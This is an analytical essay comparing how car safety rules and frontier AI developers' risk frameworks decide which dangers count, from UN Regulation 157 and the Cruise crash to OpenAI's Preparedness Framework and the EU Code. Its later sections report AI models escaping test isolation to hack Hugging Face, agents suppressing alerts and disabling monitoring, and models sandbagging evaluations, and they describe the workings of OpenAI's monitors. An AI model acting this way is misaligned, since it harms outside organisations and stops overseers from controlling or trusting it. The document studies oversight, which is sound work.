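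A collision outside these definitions is still subject to the general duty. The regulation accepts that a system may not avoid every crash in other conditions, but forbids it to switch off or unreasonably change how it controls the car. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this in an audit. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) separates the regulation's specific requirements, which a car can pass or fail in a test, from its general ones. For a general requirement, the manufacturer has to establish which collisions are foreseeable and preventable and show that its car avoids them. Regulation 157 therefore fixes the boundary for a few situations and requires the manufacturer to defend one for all others.

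An annex gives some guidance on which collisions are preventable, using two models of a competent and careful driver. In both, the driver responds to danger only by braking. An authority that relied on these models alone would class a crash as unpreventable if a driver could have avoided it only by steering around the other car.

The regulation has also been somewhat rigid. Its first version capped the speed of these systems at 60 km/h, which on a motorway mostly limits them to traffic jams. Germany proposed raising the cap to 130 km/h in September 2020, according to a session record kept by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle rules and their drafts. The regulation had not yet taken effect then, but the higher cap did not come into force until January 2023. A manufacturer with a safe 130 km/h system would have had to wait. However, the low cap was a deliberate first step, so at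 least part of the delay was a precaution.

### Declaring where the car will drive

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer has designed it to operate safely. These can include types of road, speeds, weather, light and regions. The UN's rule on driver assistance, as the European Union published it, defines automated driving by reference to this domain. A driver may disengage from driving only if the system can manage every situation reasonably expected within the domain. A manufacturer that excludes snow from the domain therefore does not have to show that its car can drive in it.

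Declaring narrow operating conditions resembles using a narrow world model to make a controller easier to approve. But a car can often keep to its declared limits, for example by refusing to start in fog, while a grid controller can't avoid an attacker. A manufacturer can honestly narrow the domain if the car stays out of the excluded conditions, or leaves them safely when they arise. If the car keeps driving in them, it still faces the hard cases that the manufacturer left out of the declaration.

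Suppose an automated car has one serious crash per 10 million kilometres in ordinary weather and 20 in heavy rain, and 5% of its driving would be in heavy rain. Its overall rate would be 1.95 crashes per 10 million kilometres. The manufacturer excludes heavy rain from the car's declared operating conditions and claims a rate of 1.

| What the car does in heavy rain | Claimed crashes per 10 million km | Actual crashes per 10 million km |
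|---|---|---|
| Always detects it and stops driving itself | 1 | 1 |
| Fails to detect a quarter of it | 1 | 1.25 |
| Never detects it | 1 | 1.95 |

The manufacturer would submit the same analysis in all three cases, so a regulator has to test both how the car drives in the dry and how well it recognises rain. Even the first row is incomplete, because if the car hands over to its driver in a cloudburst, any crash that follows counts as the human driver's and does not appear in the figures.

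Regulation 157 addresses some of this. It lists events that are likely to require a handover, including roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. When a load falls, the car has to cope with the first moments itself, because a driver who has been reading can't take over instantly. If the driver doesn't respond to a handover request, the system must perform a risk-minimising manoeuvre, such as coming to a stop. It must also be impossible to activate a system that can no longer meet the regulation's requirements. The manufacturer therefore has to get the limits of the domain right too.

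The domain can also excuse a manufacturer from scenarios that a regulator has written down. A drafting note that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces describes additional scenarios for lane keeping systems, whose relevance depends on the operational design domain. For each scenario, the manufacturer either explains why its system will never need to handle the situation or describes what the system would do. This is a good arrangement if the inspector can check the explanation. The inspector can easily use the car's thermometer to check a claim that the car does not operate below freezing. A claim that it does not operate where animals may cross is harder to check because a deer can jump a motorway fence.

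A very narrow domain can be useful in research if nobody mistakes it for the real one. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes in Micro-Operational Design Domains*, tested software for a shunting locomotive in a simulated Munich rail yard. They limited the trial to one route, a clear sky and the hours between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and openly treated this as the first part of a larger domain. Even within these limits, the software failed in several ways over 56 runs. It reliably detected obstacles less than 2 metres across but missed larger ones, and it stopped for objects on the next track because its digital map was too coarse. On an empty track it drove past its destination because it had not been programmed to check whether it had arrived.

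Schäfer and Cichon used plain cubes from half a metre to 3 metres in size as obstacles. A list of named obstacles, such as people and rabbits, is never complete, and they argue that generic shapes could avoid this problem. Cubes solve only part of it, because real obstacles can differ from them in ways that affect a sensor, such as how well they reflect light. But tests with the cubes revealed a fault involving large objects that tests based on a list of small animals would have missed.

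### Counting scenarios inside the domain

Even an honestly declared operating domain contains more situations than anyone can test, so engineers group them into classes, such as a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes for Automated Driving*, note that the number of classes has to be finite and manageable, while each class usually contains infinitely many concrete cases. A regulator who requires "left turns" therefore leaves open which speeds, distances and movements the manufacturer will simulate. Putze and colleagues measure how varied a chosen collection of cases is, which would help an inspector spot a collection that repeats the same easy turn but would not reveal that a whole class was missing.

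Engineers need records of real traffic to find missing classes. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that connect scenario databases so that a manufacturer can search several at once for situations relevant to its domain. Individual databases often cover a single region or country, and rare events may be absent from all of them. With good records of how often each situation occurs, an analyst can estimate the total risk by multiplying each situation's frequency by the chance of a crash and the crash's severity, then adding up the products across the domain.

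### Required scenarios combined with a safety case

European Union Regulation 2022/1426, on the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, fixes part of the boundary and requires the manufacturer to justify the rest. It sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must use, including lane changes, cut-ins and crossings at junctions. The manufacturer must add any other scenarios that are relevant to its declared operating conditions. The regulation also sets criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks, and whether its simulations and other tests are valid.

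The EU regulation also suggests a numerical target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. As with the grid controller's limit, the result depends on which situations the manufacturer counts.

The UN has drafted Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the text on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation includes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vote did not make the regulation binding, and in a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting parties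 six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object, and it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

At the same session, the forum voted on a parallel global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States and China. The regulation is a template rather than binding law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, and any country that finds it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation.

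Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks (session record in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulators then audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. They may also ask for demonstrations or more tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft global text.

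Some of the boundary remains fixed. An annex to the draft UN regulation lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals that a system may have to deal with. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting. According to the session record, the annex already treats animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists. The dispute was about which actors the general duties protect, which testing could not have settled.

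The manufacturer still has a lot of influence over what the authority checks. Under a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), assessors would choose scenarios for confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's evidence, based on the system's features, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor who takes scenarios only from the safety case will mostly test what the manufacturer has already thought of. A good assessor would look for gaps in the safety case, but that takes knowledge of the system and of local roads.

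The human benchmark is partly a choice too. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have the manufacturer explain how it works out what a competent and careful driver can do, allowing for national differences. The manufacturer could use a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt to measure competence, in which expert assessors ride along and judge how well people keep their distance. So far the method covers only following another car on a motorway, and they think extending it to the full variety of situations and driving cultures in Europe would take far more work.

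Regulators know that the text has gaps. In autumn 2026 Britain circulated a list of inconsistencies, including requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan raised the concern that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident when a single AI model does everything in the car from perception to decisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as final proof that the technology works. There have been no approvals yet under the UN regulation, so nobody can say whether audited safety cases cover more of the real dangers than Regulation 157's formulas do.

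### Fixing the questions: UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, sets the topics a safety case must address but leaves the answers to the manufacturer. The topics include the operational design domain, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. Under each topic, the standard lists prompts that the safety case has to consider. Some prompts are mandatory, and the manufacturer may set others aside if it explains why. The standard also calls for an independent assessment.

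UL 4600 contains no equivalent of the 1.18-second threshold. A manufacturer has to argue that its car handles cut-ins acceptably, but the standard sets no gap, braking rate or maximum number of crashes. Two manufacturers can therefore both conform while making very different claims about how safe their cars are.

This kind of list helps prevent manufacturers from silently omitting hazards. If a prompt mentions people lying in the road and the manufacturer considers that possibility negligible, the manufacturer has to write that down, and an assessor can ask for the evidence. The list also adapts to unfamiliar designs more easily than a formula, since the manufacturer of a car without a steering wheel can answer the same question in its own way. But a weak answer still counts unless the assessor rejects it. The "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about is a real danger because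 a company has hundreds of headings to fill.

The UL 4600 standard is voluntary in the United States, where no federal rule requires a safety case for an automated car. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and its list of possible chapters includes one on the safety case.

### How manufacturers tuned cars to fixed tests

Older vehicle tests provide better evidence on gaming because researchers could compare the results with real driving. For years the EU measured fuel consumption by running cars on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with records from drivers and company fleets. It found that in 2001 cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the test, and by the mid-2010s about 40% more.

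The growth of the gap matters more than its size. Real drivers use air conditioning and accelerate harder than the test did, so some gap was always likely. Had that been the whole explanation, the gap should have stayed fairly steady. The ICCT attributed much of the increase to manufacturers' growing use of leeway in the test procedure. They could choose favourable tyres, for instance, or start with a fully charged battery so that the engine did less work. These choices were legal and the measurements could be accurate. (Volkswagen's diesel software, which recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran, was fraud.)

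A widening gap can cancel most of an apparent improvement. If official consumption had fallen by a quarter over the period, consumption on the road would have fallen by less than 4% (0.75 × 1.40 / 1.09 = 0.963). In 2017 the EU began replacing the test with a longer, more realistic one. The ICCT later found a much smaller gap under the new procedure, but carmakers still had an incentive to tune cars to the test, and the gap was growing again, from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to about 14% for those registered in 2022.

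Carmakers' response to crash tests is a more ambiguous case of tuning. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the outer quarter of the front on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and earned better ratings. In 2016 the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating, and one would have been rated poor.

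The test made drivers safer, so this is not gaming in the strict sense. But the gain was smaller than a buyer would have assumed from the rating, because people reasonably expect both front seats to offer similar protection. Seven models is a small sample, and a manufacturer might sensibly have started with the driver's seat, since it is always occupied. Still, six of the seven fell short on the passenger side, which the IIHS did not test, even though all had good ratings on the driver's side.

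The IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side rating in 2017. Another defence is to keep the details of a test secret, as some bank supervisors have done. But each new test adds cost, and a secret one makes it harder for honest firms to prepare.

An engineer could tune a lane keeping system in the same way, making it excellent at the cut-ins in Regulation 157's formula while neglecting those in which the other car also brakes. The general duty to avoid preventable collisions is meant to stop this, but it will do so only if the authority examines cases the formula doesn't cover.

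### The Cruise crash

California left much more of the boundary to the manufacturer. The state required companies to declare an operational design domain and certify that they had tested their vehicles and judged them safe, but it gave them no list of crashes to avoid. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under that system. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She suffered serious injuries.

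Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact to avoid blocking traffic. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not detect that a person was under the car.

This crash happened within the operational design domain, on a city street that Cruise had chosen and in conditions it had accepted. The software had a procedure for responding to collisions, but the procedure depended on the software's identification of what the car had hit, and did not adequately allow for that identification being wrong while someone was trapped. An inspector who checked only whether Cruise had considered collisions would have missed this flaw.

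Mileage-based testing would probably not have exposed the problem; someone would have had to anticipate the situation and stage it. In its recall of 950 vehicles that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such events occur at random, a fleet that drives 5 million miles has a 5% to 39% chance of encountering at least one.

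Regulation 157's crash-avoidance formulas would not have helped, because they concern what happens before an impact. The regulation also requires the vehicle to respond to a collision in line with traffic law, for example by stopping. The Cruise taxi did stop, and the harm came from its moving again. A stricter rule could have kept it there until a person had checked underneath, however the software classified the impact. But the city's fire chief had already complained that stalled robotaxis were getting in the way of her crews, and such a rule would leave more of them in the road after minor bumps. Cruise's recall made a narrower change, updating the software to keep its cars stationary after a collision like this one.

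California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the state's motor vehicle department said the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its vehicles. Cruise had at first failed to tell regulators plainly that its car had dragged the woman, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The false report went beyond gaming, and the episode also showed how much California's arrangement relied on the company, which had defined the operating conditions, judged its own cars safe and supplied the first account of the crash.

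## Frontier AI developers' own risk frameworks

Cruise had to declare its operating conditions to the state, whereas frontier AI developers published most of their safety frameworks before any law required one, and each chose which dangers its framework would cover. The frameworks have different names but work in much the same way. A developer lists the capabilities that worry it, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and promises certain safeguards if a model crosses it. A danger that is not on the list has no threshold, so it cannot trigger the safeguards.

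### Five lists of dangers

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, compared the frameworks of five developers. It also looked for frameworks from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but found no public ones. The table shows what each of the five frameworks covered at that time. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

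| Developer and framework | Included | Deferred or under study | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | CBRN weapons; AI that does AI research autonomously | Cyber operations | Persuasion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy; self-replication; deliberate underperformance in tests; undermining safeguards | Persuasion |
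| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research | Misalignment | None named |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Cyber attacks; chemical and biological weapons | None named | Any risk that fails its four criteria |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons and cyber attacks; loss of control | None named | None named |

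At least two of these rows are outdated. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own.

Chemical and biological weapons were the only danger that all five developers fully included. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included nuclear weapons, while OpenAI deferred them. Google DeepMind covered harmful manipulation, which Anthropic and OpenAI left out. These companies build similar systems and read the same research, so most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in judgment. An unusually manipulative model could need extra safeguards under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's.

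The "none named" entries are hard to interpret, because a developer may have studied a danger and dismissed it or may never have considered it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind attributes its selection of dangers to early research without describing a method, and xAI describes no formal process. Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to criticise for the dangers they left out, mainly because they documented those omissions.

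### OpenAI's five criteria

The most explicit test for admitting a danger is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI sets thresholds, tests and safeguards for a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
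3. **Severe:** the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source. Meta requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable, so measurability appears to be OpenAI's addition.

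The case for requiring measurability is fairly strong, because a promise to act at a threshold commits the developer to nothing if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But whether researchers can measure a danger depends on how advanced their methods are, which has little to do with how large the danger is. Suppose a developer has a good test for one danger and puts its probability at 1 in 1,000. It has no test for a second danger, and can say only that the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Those two figures average about 1 in 200, so the second danger is about five times as likely on the developer's own estimates, but it fails the criterion because the developer can't measure it.

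OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons comes close to this. It moved them to a lower tier, called research categories, and explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which are a reason to think the risk is low. But it judged that nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe, so it said it would prioritise research on them.

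Including a capability in the lower tier is better than leaving it out. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for the capabilities in this tier and may promote them later, though it sets no deadline. Some can already affect its decisions. For example, if OpenAI finds that a model deliberately underperforms in tests, it can assume a pessimistic upper bound on the model's real ability. But someone must first notice the underperformance, and a model that hides its abilities well would also pass the tests for biological weapons and cyber attacks. OpenAI's measurements for its main categories therefore depend partly on a capability that it cannot yet measure reliably.

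The fixed 2021 baseline is a strength of the "net new" criterion because it makes gradual increases in risk visible. If each of ten successive models made an attacker 10% more effective than the one before, the tenth would make the attacker about 2.6 times as effective as at the start (1.1 to the tenth power), although no single release would look alarming. However, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remains more protective than its competitor.

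OpenAI also applies these criteria itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models, company leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those leaders. Outside experts can advise but cannot add a danger to the list.

### Why two developers left out persuasion

Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous and consulted experts about it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic concluded the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. OpenAI said it left persuasion out of its framework because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for users, investigations of influence campaigns and support for laws on labelling AI-generated content.

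Even *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly harsh review, agrees with removing persuasion from the framework. It treats AI's capacity to manipulate and deceive as a greater concern than AI changing people's views. This distinction is useful because a model that talks an engineer into revealing a password poses a different problem from one that sways voters, and OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy does mention such deception. Still, a framework designed for sudden or irreversible disasters will tend to exclude harm that builds up slowly, however large it becomes. OpenAI chose which kind of harm the framework would cover, and that choice does not show that persuasion is safe.

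Anthropic's reason is weaker. It justifies not setting a precise threshold, but Anthropic could still have listed persuasion as an emerging category under evaluation, as it did with cyber operations. Google DeepMind had much the same research to draw on when it included harmful manipulation four months later, and the European Union's code of practice makes manipulation one of four risks that signatories must always consider. A reactor analyst who knowingly leaves out a risk would normally try to put an upper limit on it. When giving their reasons, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimated how much harm persuasion could do.

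### Looking for dangers that nobody has listed

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The 2025 version dropped "unknown unknowns" as a category. The same critical review welcomes this change, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Removing an unused category does no harm, but OpenAI still needs some way to find new dangers.

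The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic relied mainly on adversarial testing, in which people attack a model to expose its faults, and on rewards for reporting flaws. These methods can reveal unexpected problems, but people paid to get around a company's safeguards will mostly find ways to do that. Meta searched more directly, by holding workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designing new assessments if they found any.

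### The Hugging Face incident

A developer can identify the right danger and still require too little protection at the stage where it arises. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to allow full testing. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model.

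OpenAI had written this hazard down in 2025. Its framework warned that models able to bypass isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. What it required in response depended on the stage of use and on the model's capability, which it rated "High" or, above that, "Critical". For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it required:

- security controls during development;
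- safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company;
- safeguards against misuse before external release.

The framework did not make clear which safeguards a safety test required. A test is part of development, so a High model needed security controls. But OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment, and its testing rules did not specify whether a large evaluation counted as such a deployment. Safeguards throughout development became mandatory only at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company first placed a model at that level on 1 September. That model, Astra, had no part in the July incident. The framework allowed OpenAI to apply its rules to a model earlier if forecasts suggested a severe risk during development, but the company decided when to do so.

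OpenAI's framework was mainly a procedure for deciding about deployment. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version, describes how an advisory group would use reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to recommend whether it was safe enough to deploy. Feakins and colleagues criticise the same emphasis in safety cases for frontier AI. OpenAI treated evaluations as evidence about risk and gave much less attention in the framework to the risk that an evaluation creates. The testing method made this gap more serious. To find out what an attacker could extract from a model, evaluators were to use a version that rarely refuses requests, with the most capable settings and the best available tools. This is sensible, but it makes the model most capable and least restrained during the test.

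OpenAI's monitoring had a similar limit. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it had concentrated on high-risk internal deployments and on frontier reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. By that description, it would have covered a safety evaluation only if OpenAI classed the evaluation as a high-risk deployment.

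Anthropic, like OpenAI, underestimated the risks of its own tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that three of Anthropic's models also reached the internet from an evaluation environment and hacked outside organisations.

None of this is evidence of gaming, which would require that OpenAI kept evaluations outside the strictest rules in order to obtain a favourable verdict. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the incident, which he called entirely foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, after assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If he proves this, he will have shown negligence or deception, but press accounts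 of the suit contain no claim of gaming. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the suit singles OpenAI out.

### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the July incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. It had promised to halt development of any such model until it specified them, and expected to update its framework before one appeared. A Critical model might already have existed when OpenAI announced the rewrite of the framework.

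The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and to all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

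OpenAI then replayed the July activity through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This suggests that the wider scope would have made a difference, though OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood. An event in September is better evidence because it wasn't staged. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

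However, monitoring a stage does not make it safe. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI has also moved its safety decisions to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the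 next stage. It also rules out live internet access in frontier training.

Outsiders now have a limited role in checking those earlier stages. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly complains that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet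 for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, a team of six will spend four months assessing four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will also publish the questions it could not assess. That list could be the most useful part for judging coverage, since developers rarely publish what their own assessments missed.

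### What California's law fixes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and fixes part of the boundary for the largest developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

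- the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyber attack or a crime such as murder or theft;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The framework must cover risks from a model's use inside the company as well as after release.

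This definition covers some risks that OpenAI's framework had deferred or excluded. It includes nuclear weapons, whether or not OpenAI can measure a model's ability to help build one. Its threshold for harm is also much lower. If an AI system acting without supervision carried out a cyber attack that destroyed $20 billion of property and killed nobody, the harm would be 20 times the state's threshold but well below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition. The law is narrower in other respects. It omits persuasion, and it also omits cyber attacks that a human criminal directs with a model's help, which OpenAI's framework covers.

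OpenAI has dealt with the mismatch by keeping two documents. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the California law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework says that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and that OpenAI will keep using the older framework to manage the most serious dangers. That is reasonable if the internal rules are stricter, but anyone checking whether OpenAI has assessed a particular danger has to read both documents.

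SB 53 leaves most of the substance to the developer, including the capability thresholds, tests, safeguards and acceptable level of risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little and word it vaguely. Publication partly counters this, because rivals, journalists and legislators can compare the promises. The claims in Bonta's suit, as reported by CBS News, rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, so a judge may have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions during testing were adequate, and not only whether it kept its promises.

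## Required risk lists for general-purpose AI in the EU and China

The European Union and China give developers longer instructions than California does, including lists of risks to assess. California defines the catastrophes that a large developer must plan for but leaves the tests and thresholds to the developer. The EU and Chinese lists barely overlap. The EU list covers four dangers from the most capable models, and developers must also look for others. The Chinese list covers 31 kinds of harm, most of them concerning what a chatbot might write, and comes with minimum numbers of test questions and pass marks.

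The EU's list is in a code of practice for the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and developers that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following it. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

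### Four named risks and a search for others

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require every signatory to assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps to cause attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
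- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Measure 2.1 of the Code also requires a search for further risks, in three steps:

1. The developer compiles a list of candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which range from major accidents to privacy and non-human welfare. It must also take account of past incidents and of anything relevant from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.
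2. It analyses each candidate's nature and sources. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the Act's definition: the risk is specific to advanced capabilities, affects the EU market significantly and can spread at scale. Others, such as speed and irreversibility, only add weight.
3. It decides which candidates are systemic risks of this particular model.

A developer can dismiss a real danger at the second step. Suppose it suspects that its chatbot makes some lonely users more isolated. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, so the danger belongs on the list of candidates. But an older, weaker chatbot could have the same effect, so the developer may conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. This chapter then doesn't require it to develop scenarios, run tests or add safeguards for that danger. The developer has to describe how it searched for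 risks in the Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office when it releases a model, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to list the candidates it rejected. The AI Office can ask for the developer's records of key decisions.

For each of the four required risks, the developer must define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. For other risks that the developer identifies, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. These rules avoid the problem with OpenAI's framework, which sets no thresholds for dangers that OpenAI cannot measure. They also require OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, to set a measurable level for manipulation, although both had left persuasion out of their own 2025 frameworks.

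### Scenarios

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk but leaves their number and level of detail to the developer. A developer could argue that it had complied whether it modelled cyber offence with a single scenario about a criminal who writes malware or with ten, including attacks on hospitals and on the developer itself.

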